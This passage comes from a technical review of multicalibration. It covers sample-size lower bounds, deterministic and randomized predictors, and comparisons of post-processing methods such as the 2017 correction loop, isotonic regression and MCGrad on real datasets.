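1. Because the staircase never goes down, the sign of v − p\*(x) is a threshold sign for every prediction v. The groups can approximate every threshold sign using weights with a small total, as the Walsh groups can. The average distance between p and p\* is therefore at most 6(1 + log₂ m) times the multicalibration error.
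2. The possible staircases all differ from one another in at least an eighth of the hidden bits, so any two are at least γ/16 apart on average. A predictor within γ/64 of the truth on average is closer to the true staircase than to any other, and so reveals every bit.
3. Detecting a shift of γ at one position takes about 1/γ² observations there, which is of order m². With m/2 hidden bits, the sample must have order m³ people. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this count rigorous.

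The groups come from blocks of positions whose lengths are powers of 2. The first r positions always split into blocks of different lengths. For instance, the first 11 are a block of 8, a block of 2 and a block of 1. For each length, the construction gives every block a string of pluses and minuses, with any two strings nearly uncorrelated. Each place in the strings defines two groups, the positions whose block has a plus there and the positions whose block has a minus. It also defines a function that is 1 on the plus group and −1 on the minus group. Multiplying each of these functions by a given block's sign in that place, then averaging over the places, gives 1 inside that block and close to 0 in every other block of the same length.

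This takes only on the order of log⁴(1/ε) groups. Walsh functions represent thresholds exactly, using parities of binary digits instead of nearly uncorrelated strings. According to the paper, a sample of Walsh groups would also work here. With the constants in the proof, the block construction uses fewer groups than the full Walsh family only when there are at least about 134 million positions.

The online construction would be too easy for the learner here, because its contexts reveal every true mean and the error is now an average over the whole population. The learner could predict the revealed means and have zero error without any data, so the staircase construction has to hide some information about the true means. Neither the online lower bound nor this one implies the other.

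The constants in the staircase proof are poor. With 64 positions, the proof applies only to predictors with an error below about 4 in ten million, so it shows how the sample size grows but is of little use for any particular audit.

### A fixed number of groups

If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, the sample size is only of order 1/ε². The learner can predict the sample average in each cell of people with identical memberships. With C cells and n people, the expected summed error is at most about √(C/n)/2. For ε = 0.01, that gives:

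| Yes-or-no groups | Cells, at most | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain calibration) | 1 | 2,500 |
| 5 | 32 | 80,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 2.6 billion |

The general bound of 1/ε³ comes to a million people here, before constants and logarithms. The cell method needs fewer people than that for five groups, but far too many for twenty unless most of the cells are empty. With twenty groups, 2^20/ε² falls below 1/ε³ only when ε is less than about one in a million. The 1/ε² rate for a fixed number of groups is therefore of little use to an auditor with a few dozen attributes.

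### Three groups that depend on the forecast

Online, a fixed number of groups is enough to make the problem harder if the groups may depend on the forecast as well as the context. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* proves that three such groups force an error of order T^(2/3) over T rounds. The contexts cycle through a grid of about T^(1/3) numbers, and in a round with context x the outcome is 1 with probability x. For a small margin η, of order T^(−1/3), the groups are:

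- rounds in which the forecast is at least η above x
- rounds in which it is at least η below x
- rounds in which it is within η of x.

Exactly one group applies in each round. Forecasts are too high on average in the first group and too low in the second, so the errors within each group can't cancel. If a constant fraction of the rounds fall in these two groups, the error is of order ηT, which is T^(2/3). Otherwise most forecasts are within η of the truth. Because η is small enough that no forecast is within η of the truth in two different contexts, the noise from different contexts can't cancel. Each context occurs in about T^(2/3) rounds, which leave noise of order T^(1/3), and over T^(1/3) contexts this again adds up to T^(2/3).

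For plain calibration, the best possible online error lies somewhere between T^0.54389 and slightly below T^(2/3). Dividing by T and solving for the number of rounds makes the online rates comparable with those for a fixed sample:

| Requirement | People in a fixed sample | Online rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain calibration | 1/ε² | Between 1/ε^2.19 and slightly below 1/ε³ |
| Multicalibration | 1/ε³ | 1/ε³ |

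Facing an adversary instead of a random sample thus makes plain calibration harder, but it doesn't change the exponent for multicalibration.

### Fixing the coin tosses

A predictor that picks a saved rule at random can give two applicants with identical files different probabilities. This complicates audits and is awkward for a lender that has to explain its decisions. Until June 2026, the best bound for *deterministic* predictors, which always give the same file the same prediction, was about 1/ε⁶ samples.

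Noarov and Roth give an example where the obvious remedy, tossing the coins in advance once for each possible file, fails. Half the population has file A and never has the outcome, and the other half has file B and always does. The predictor gives A a prediction of 1/3 with probability 2/3, and 2/3 otherwise. It gives B a prediction of 2/3 with probability 2/3, and 1/3 otherwise. Of the people who receive 1/3, a third have file B, so the predictor is calibrated at 1/3, and likewise at 2/3. But if each file keeps only one of these values, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

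Fixing the tosses works when every file is rare, because the errors from many separate tosses average out. When a file is common, the learner can estimate its true probability directly. But with a sample of order 1/ε³, files with shares between about ε³ and ε are too common for the first method and too rare for the second. For ε = 0.01, that range runs from one person in a million to one in a hundred.

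Noarov and Roth close this gap with confidence intervals. They use part of the sample to compute an interval for each file's true probability, which is narrow for common files and runs from 0 to 1 for rare ones. The online algorithm can then predict only values in or near that file's interval. The more common a file is, the less its coin toss can change the prediction, so fixing all the tosses does little harm. The resulting deterministic predictor needs a sample of order 1/ε³, the same order as a randomized one.

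### A cheaper requirement

Calibrated multiaccuracy takes less data than multicalibration, and here randomness does help. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved in 2025 that a deterministic predictor needs at least order 1/ε^(5/2) people, even with the single test g(x) = x. They attribute this to a conflict between the two requirements. Calibration is easier with few predicted values, since checking each value takes many people, but multiaccuracy requires predictions that follow the truth closely enough to have the right correlation with x.

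In the hard case, the true probability at each of k evenly spaced positions x is 1/4 + x/2 plus a hidden shift of order 1/k². Calibration and multiaccuracy together bound the mean squared distance between the predictions and 1/4 + x/2 by a constant times ε. The distance itself can therefore be about √ε, so the predictions can separate only about 1/√ε positions. With k of that size, each hidden shift is of order ε and takes about 1/ε² people to detect, so all the positions together require about 1/ε^(5/2) people.

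In *Calibrated Multiaccuracy*, Lu, Noarov and Roth (2026) extended this lower bound to randomized predictors and found an algorithm that matches it, up to logarithms, when the number of tests is at most a power of 1/ε. The algorithm rounds predictions at random while preserving their average. For example, it rounds 0.43 to 0.4 with probability 0.7 and to 0.5 with probability 0.3. The average prediction in every group stays the same, so the rounding doesn't affect multiaccuracy.

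It also makes rounding less harmful to calibration. Some people rounded to 0.5 had a lower original prediction and others had a higher one, and the rounding errors cancel if the upward and downward errors balance. Lu and colleagues choose a grid on which they nearly balance, which cuts the rounding error from order 1/K to order 1/K². Setting 1/K² equal to the noise, √(K/n), gives K = n^(1/5). For a million people, that means about 16 values and an error of about 0.004, compared with 0.01 for multicalibration, ignoring constants and logarithms. The errors need not balance within a group, so this method doesn't achieve multicalibration.

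For deterministic predictors, Lu and colleagues prove that the rate is 1/ε^(8/3) when the number of tests is a power of 1/ε. At ε = 0.01, this means about 215,000 people, compared with 100,000 for a randomized predictor and a million for multicalibration. A lender might well accept needing about twice as much data to avoid random predictions, but the deterministic construction can take exponential time.

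The lower bound also means that a fixed number of groups guarantees the 1/ε² rate only if membership is yes or no. Multicalibration on just two groups, g(x) = x and the whole population, implies calibrated multiaccuracy, so it needs at least order 1/ε^(5/2) people.

Making good decisions takes even less data. Gibbs and Tibshirani construct a deterministic omnipredictor for all bounded *proper* losses (those for which reporting the true probability is optimal) from data on about d/ε² people, where d is the VC dimension of the comparison class. Someone who needs only omniprediction for such losses would use more data than necessary by aiming for multicalibration.

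### Groups too numerous to list

The algorithms with the best rates keep a separate weight for every group, which is impossible for a family such as all small decision trees. In October 2026, Okoroafor studied learners that can access the family only through an empirical risk minimization subroutine, which returns the group function with the largest weighted sum. A sample of order d/ε³ and a polynomial number of calls to the subroutine are enough for these learners, where d is the family's VC dimension. Earlier methods of this kind needed a sample of order 1/ε⁷ or more.

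A direct approach would run one online learner for each of the 2^K ways to assign signs to the K predicted values. Okoroafor instead uses the rows of a Hadamard matrix, a square table of pluses and minuses whose rows are orthogonal to each other. In the standard version, the rows are the Walsh functions, defined here on the grid of predicted values. With 101 predicted values, this reduces the number of sign patterns from about 2.5 × 10³⁰ to 256.

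The drawback of this saving is that each Walsh function may capture only part of the summed error. Suppose a group's biases at four predicted values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −0.01. The summed error is 0.04, but every Walsh function gives a signed sum of only ±0.02. In general, by Parseval's identity, some Walsh function gives a signed sum whose absolute value is at least 1/√K times the summed error. Each learner's own error is of order √(d/n), so the multicalibration error is of order √(Kd/n). With K about 1/ε, reducing that error to ε takes on the order of d/ε³ samples.

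A learner that can list the family, or a finite set of functions that approximates it, needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε² people. For ε = 0.1 and d = 100, that is 11,000 people, compared with 100,000 through the subroutine. Okoroafor proves that learning through the subroutine requires the extra data when d lies between about 1/ε and some power of 1/ε. For the swap error, even a learner that can list the family needs on the order of d/ε³ people in the worst case.

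The proof for the subroutine uses about 1/ε blocks of about d positions each. At each position, the true probability is above or below the block's central value by an amount of order ε, depending on a hidden sign. A few groups in the family follow the hidden signs, and the subroutine would reveal the signs if it returned one of these groups. But the family also contains exponentially many random decoys. For any weights the learner submits without knowing the signs, some decoy scores at least as high as these groups, so the subroutine can return the decoy. The learner then has to estimate about d/ε signs from the data, each of which takes data from about 1/ε² people. Since these families depend on the hidden signs, the theorem doesn't show that a family with a known description, such as small decision trees, needs this much data.

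## What post-processing achieves on real data

The sample-size bounds describe worst-case populations. On real data, the benefit of post-processing depends mostly on how well calibrated the model already is and how many people are in the data used to correct it. In published experiments, the effect of post-processing ranges from increasing the error to cutting it by more than 90%.

### The first broad test

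In *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times on nine datasets. Five were tables of records about people, covering income, bank marketing, credit card default, mortgages and medical care. Two contained text (online comments and product reviews) and two images (faces and lymph node tissue). Each dataset had 10 to 20 overlapping groups, such as black women or married people over 60, and every group made up more than 0.5% of the data.

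They tested the 2017 correction loop and a newer family of algorithms by Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao. For comparison, they also tested standard recalibration methods that ignore groups. The most successful of these was *isotonic regression*, which uses observed outcomes to fit a new value to each score and never gives a higher score a lower value. The main error measure averages residuals over nearby predictions instead of fixed bins, and is taken for the worst group, regardless of its size.

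These are the worst-group errors on the medical survey, the smallest dataset, with about 10,000 people:

| Model | Uncorrected | 2017 loop | Newer family | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.076 | 0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.101 | 0.084 |
| Logistic regression | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0.090 | 0.097 |
| Decision tree | 0.166 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.186 |
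| Support vector machine | 0.186 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.218 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.287 | 0.104 | 0.155 | 0.122 |

The first three models were well calibrated before correction, and no method improved them by a statistically significant amount. The last three were badly calibrated and improved a lot. But the 2017 loop gives the same result for all six models, probably because its best setting used all the training data for correction and left none for training the model. If so, the loop replaced the models instead of repairing them. Someone with a badly calibrated support vector machine would do better to switch to logistic regression, which has a lower worst-group error without any correction and an accuracy of 86.6%, against 83.5% for the loop.

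Results were similar on the other tabular datasets. On three of them, the well-calibrated models improved by at most 0.01. The exception was the mortgage data, where these models started with larger errors and improved by 0.03 to 0.07. Hansen and colleagues point to proofs that minimizing a loss over large neural networks can produce multicalibration by itself, though the proofs assume an idealized training procedure.

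Large networks for text and images gained more. The 2017 loop reduced the worst-group error in five of six experiments, for example from 0.07 to 0.02 for a vision model on tissue images and from 0.06 to 0.043 for a language model on online comments. Isotonic regression did better on the language model, with an error of 0.032. It improved four of the six models and has no settings to tune. The newer family needed at least 15 different settings to get the best result on each of the 30 combinations of model and table. Searching the settings for one model took one to two hours with 100,000 records.

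### How much data to hold out

Data used for correction is usually unavailable for training, which can make the model less accurate. For a neural network on the mortgage data, Hansen and colleagues got the lowest worst-group error by holding out 40% of the training data for correction, and the highest accuracy by holding out 10%. Accuracy was about two percentage points lower with the 40% holdout.

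Using the same data to train and correct a model avoids this choice but is risky. A neural network may fit its training data so closely that the data contain hardly any group errors to correct, even though the network makes errors on new people. Reuse mostly did no harm on the mortgage data, but on the credit card data it raised the worst-group error of many corrected models by 0.05 to 0.1.

The safest approach is to train the model on all the data except a validation set and a test set, then measure its worst-group error on the validation set. If the error is too large, isotonic regression is worth trying next, because it is fast and needs little data. Multicalibration requires giving up training data, so it is worth trying only if isotonic regression fails, with several held-out shares such as 10%, 20% and 40%. The final model should be chosen using the validation set, with the original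 model among the candidates. The test set then gives a fair estimate of the chosen model's error, because it wasn't used to make any of these choices.

### Boosting with the current score as a feature

The 2017 loop needs a list of groups, which engineers often struggle to draw up. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a method from the technology company Meta that needs only a list of features. It uses gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. One round works as follows:

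1. Add each person's current prediction to their features.
2. Fit up to 94 trees, with at most five leaves each, to reduce the logarithmic loss. Add their outputs to the current prediction on a log-odds scale.
3. Multiply the result by a constant, usually close to 1, that lowers the loss further.
4. Check the loss on validation data. If it has gone up, discard the round and stop.

When MCGrad has found the best number of rounds this way, it repeats that many rounds on all the data.

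The current prediction is a feature, so a single tree can pick out a slice such as women over 60 with predictions between 0.3 and 0.4. One correction can create errors elsewhere, as in the 2017 loop, so the method needs several rounds.

The extra feature also makes overfitting easier. Among people with very low predictions, a small leaf may contain nobody with the outcome by chance, and the tree would then push their predictions towards zero. MCGrad therefore requires the sum of p(x)·(1 − p(x)) over each leaf to be at least 20. At predictions of 0.01, a leaf needs about 2,000 people to meet this requirement.

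Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on eleven tasks with between 11,079 and 3.2 million people, starting each time from logistic regression. They used the measure from Guy and colleagues, in units of the standard deviation that a perfect predictor would have in each group. In these units, the same bias counts for more in a larger sample. They computed it for the groups that Hansen and colleagues had used, fewer than 15 per task, and for a large collection of groups generated by combining features. These are the average reductions in error:

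| Method | Generated groups | Named groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| Method of Jin and colleagues | 11.9% | 51% |
| 2017 loop | 1.4% | 36% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |

On the generated groups, MCGrad had the lowest error in ten of the eleven tasks. It also reduced logarithmic loss by an average of 10.4%.

Much of this advantage comes from the information MCGrad can use. Isotonic regression uses only the score, and the method of Jin and colleagues uses the score and the group memberships. MCGrad uses every feature, and on one income task it ran for 35 rounds, enough for about 3,300 trees, which makes it a much stronger model than the logistic regression it corrects. The detailed results include a variant of MCGrad labelled as using group features. When predicting health insurance, this variant had an error of 27.9 on the generated groups, close to the 27.4 of the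 method of Jin and colleagues, while full MCGrad reached 10.4. On the named groups, however, the variant's error was 3.2, against 7.5 for the method of Jin and colleagues, which suggests that repeated rounds help even when the information is the same.

MCGrad is also fast. With 1,000 groups, it took about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with about 1,300 for the method of Jin and colleagues and 5,000 for the 2017 loop.

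### Results in production

At Meta, MCGrad corrects hundreds of models and produces over a million predictions per second. Meta tested it in live experiments on 27 models, all boosted trees that had already been recalibrated with *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. The MCGrad version did significantly better than the existing one on 24 of them. These experiments give stronger evidence than the benchmark does that MCGrad can improve a good model.

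On a second platform, Tax and colleagues compared test results with and without MCGrad for 120 models in one period and 65 in a later one. Overall calibration error fell for 86% of the models in both periods, with a median change of −54% in the first and −58% in the second. Logarithmic loss fell for 89% of the models in the first period and 80% in the second. But for the worst-affected tenth of models, calibration error rose by at least 8% in the first period and 26% in the second. The team traced most of the failures it examined to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from different populations, which early stopping on validation data can't protect against.

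The production figures don't include multicalibration error. They show that MCGrad makes predictions more accurate and better calibrated overall, but not whether it removes errors within groups.

### What this kind of boosting guarantees

*Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a simplified version of the method that minimizes squared error. Each round replaces the prediction p(x) with a(x, p(x)), where a is the best function in some class, and the algorithm stops when a round lowers the error by less than α. It therefore makes at most 1/α updates if each round finds the best function exactly.

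The guarantee depends on how the functions may use the current prediction. Let b be a function we want to protect, such as a group indicator, with values between −1 and 1.

| Updates the class must allow | Guarantee when the algorithm stops |
|---|---|
| Add a multiple of b(x) for everyone | Multiaccuracy error at most √α |
| Add it only in one of K prediction intervals | Multicalibration error at most K√α + 1/K |
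| Add or subtract it in each interval, with any pattern of signs | Multicalibration error at most √α + 1/K |

The multicalibration guarantees apply after rounding the final predictions to K values, because a larger error would have allowed another update.

The sign patterns make a big difference. Guaranteeing an error of 0.1 with K = 20 requires α = 0.00000625 in the second row, which allows up to 160,000 updates, and α = 0.0025 in the third, which allows at most 400. If updates can depend on intervals of both the prediction and b, post-processing can also achieve a stronger guarantee, calibration on every combination of their values.

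A small example shows why the updates need access to prediction intervals. Suppose x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true probability is 0.4 below x = 0.5 and 0.6 above it. If every update is a straight line in x, boosting ends at the best line, 0.35 + 0.3x. (The paper mistakenly gives 0.2 + 0.6x.) People with predictions between 0.4 and 0.5 then have an average prediction of 0.45, but their true probability is 0.4. An update applied only to predictions in that interval would correct this.

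The final rounding is necessary too. Suppose the true probability alternates between x + 0.1 and x − 0.1 over extremely narrow strips. Boosting with straight lines gives predictions close to x, so nearly every predicted value occurs in only one strip and is wrong by about 0.1. Rounding gives many strips the same prediction, and their errors cancel on average.

This analysis supports the design of MCGrad but gives little indication of how much data it needs. For trees of depth two on ten features, with K = 20 and 400 updates, the sample bound is around 6 × 10¹⁴ people, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Globus-Harris and Livni Navon say their method doesn't necessarily need less data than ordinary boosting, and they report no experiments. Their theorems also concern squared error, whereas MCGrad minimizes logarithmic loss.

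### Correction without individual labels

All these methods need people whose outcomes are known. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* corrects predictions using weaker information, such as a sample of people who have the outcome, a random sample without labels, and the overall share π of people with the outcome. The weighted residual of a slice is then

π × (fraction of people with the outcome who are in the slice) − (average of p(x) over everyone, counting people outside the slice as 0).

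Suppose the prevalence π of a disease is 10%. A slice with a prediction of 0.2 contains 10% of the population and 30% of the people with the disease. Its weighted residual is 0.1 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the prediction is 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1 too low. If π is instead about 6.7%, the same samples give a residual of zero, so an error in the estimate of π causes an error in the correction.

The algorithm runs the usual correction loop on such estimates. For a target error of ε, it needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, and can reuse the same samples in every round.

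The paper tests this on four of the tabular datasets from Hansen and colleagues, using six types of model and ten random splits, with 40% of the training data held out for correction. Estimates from weak labels mostly agreed well with those from true labels. They agreed less well in the setting where each known case comes with a probability of having the outcome, because another model had to supply those probabilities. Correction often helped, particularly for models trained on weak labels, because they had larger errors to begin with. On image and text data, with 20% held out, correction reduced errors without a large loss of accuracy, and Platt scaling again did well.

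These tests are easier than real applications because the weak labels came from fully labelled datasets, so the shares were known. In one of the two main comparisons on tabular data, the choice between correction methods also relied on true labels, which a user with only weak labels wouldn't have.

### When minority data are scarce

Holding out data is especially harmful for small groups. *Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) tested an alternative called *Mixup*, which creates artificial training examples by averaging the features and outcomes of two people. A variant, *Fair Mixup*, pairs members of a minority with non-members and penalizes the model for treating them differently.

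The experiments used neural networks trained to predict employment and income in ten US states over four years, for a total of 80 tasks. Each task had up to 81 groups, defined by race, disability and their combinations. Up to 55 of these groups each made up at most 0.25% of the population, and the smallest had about 30 people on average. Post-processing used the 2017 algorithm on 25% of the training data.

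Each score below is the average of two percentage changes relative to the plain network: the gain in balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome, and the reduction in the worst group's error. Balanced accuracy fell by at most 1.25% on average, so a score of 8.3 means that the worst group's error fell by about 17%.

| Method | Employment, all groups | Employment, disabled people only | Income, all groups | Income, disabled people only |
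|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | +2.9 | −23.2 | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Fair Mixup, best version | −2.3 | +3.8 | −3.3 | −10.1 |
| Post-processing | +8.3 | −15.3 | +9.9 | −17.8 |
| Mixup and post-processing | +10.4 | −29.3 | +11.6 | −11.4 |

With many groups, post-processing helped despite the loss of training data, and adding Mixup helped a little more. With disabled people as the only group, post-processing increased the error by about 30% or more. Halevy and colleagues suggest that the network was already fairly well calibrated for this large and varied group, so a fixed adjustment could do little to improve it.

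The gains for many groups are hard to interpret because the error measure has no minimum slice size. If a slice in the test data contains one person with a prediction of 0.5, its measured error is 0.5 whatever the true probability is. Even a perfect predictor would have a large worst-group error on groups of 30 people, and the study doesn't report how large.

### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in several ways that affect their results:

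| Study | Groups per dataset | Error reported | Starting models | Data for correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen and colleagues | 10 to 20, each above 0.5% of the data | Smoothed error in the worst group | Six types for tables, larger networks for text and images | 5% to 100% of training data |
| Tax and colleagues | Fewer than 15 named, many generated | Standard deviations in the worst group | Logistic regression, and Meta's own models | A validation split, then all the data |
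| Halevy and colleagues | Up to 81, some with about 30 people | Largest error in any slice | Neural networks | 25% of training data |

Tax and colleagues say that their results contradict two findings of Hansen and colleagues, that isotonic regression is often competitive and that multicalibration can cost accuracy. A different error measure could explain the first contradiction, but they also report the smoothed worst-group error for the same named groups:

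| Task | People | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | 2017 loop | MCGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical survey | 11,079 | 0.082 | 0.071 | 0.105 | 0.076 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Mortgages | 114,185 | 0.047 | 0.046 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Travel time | 1,458,542 | 0.169 | 0.203 | 0.035 | 0.035 |
| Health insurance | 3,207,990 | 0.080 | 0.078 | 0.032 | 0.011 |

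On the two smallest datasets, isotonic regression does as well as anything else, as Hansen and colleagues found. On the two largest, which they didn't test, it fails and the multicalibration methods work well. So the disagreement comes mainly from the choice of tasks. Larger samples make correction more reliable, and the two largest tasks also started with large group errors that no adjustment of the score alone could remove.

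On small datasets, the choice of error measure affects whether post-processing appears to help. In the medical survey, the 2017 loop lowered the worst-group error in standard deviations from 3.28 to 3.18 but raised the smoothed error from 0.082 to 0.105. Isotonic regression raised the first and lowered the second. Some differences between studies remain unexplained. On the bank marketing data, the 2017 loop lowered the smoothed error from 0.057 to 0.039 in the MCGrad benchmark, but Hansen and colleagues found gains of at most 0.01 on the same data for models that were already well calibrated.

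The second contradiction mostly disappears when we compare the same method across studies. In the MCGrad benchmark, the 2017 loop also made predictions worse, lowering a standard measure of ranking quality by 5% on average. MCGrad avoids this drop because it adds a stronger model.

Hansen and colleagues compared algorithms that other people had designed, but MCGrad's developers ran its benchmark themselves, which could have favored their method. They used default settings for MCGrad that they had chosen using 35 of Meta's datasets. They ran the 2017 loop with the best of four settings, and the method of Jin and colleagues with the standard settings of a software package. An independent comparison that includes ordinary boosted trees trained on the same features would show how much of MCGrad's gain is due to multicalibration.

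### Which groups the tests covered

Most of the tested groups come from named attributes and their intersections, with a few exceptions. For the text datasets, Hansen and colleagues used groups such as comments that mention "Muslim" and reviews that mention "book". The generated groups in the MCGrad benchmark combine features that nobody had chosen as protected attributes, and Guy and colleagues used groups from random splits of the data. None of these experiments tested parity groups or searched for failures among Fourier coefficients. The *Active Fourier Auditor* runs such a search on real data, but it doesn't measure calibration.

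Success on these groups is therefore weak evidence about more complicated errors. MCGrad's trees have at most five leaves, so each tree depends on at most four features. Suppose all combinations of yes-or-no attributes are equally common, everyone starts with a prediction of 0.5, and the residual is a multiple of a parity of five attributes. Every such tree then has zero correlation with the residual, so MCGrad would correct nothing except chance patterns in the sample, however wrong the predictions were.

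Nobody knows how common such errors are in real data, but the ones that involve only a few attributes would be easy to look for. Six of the eleven tasks in the MCGrad benchmark have data on more than 600,000 people, which is far more than needed to search all parities of at most three out of 20 attributes.
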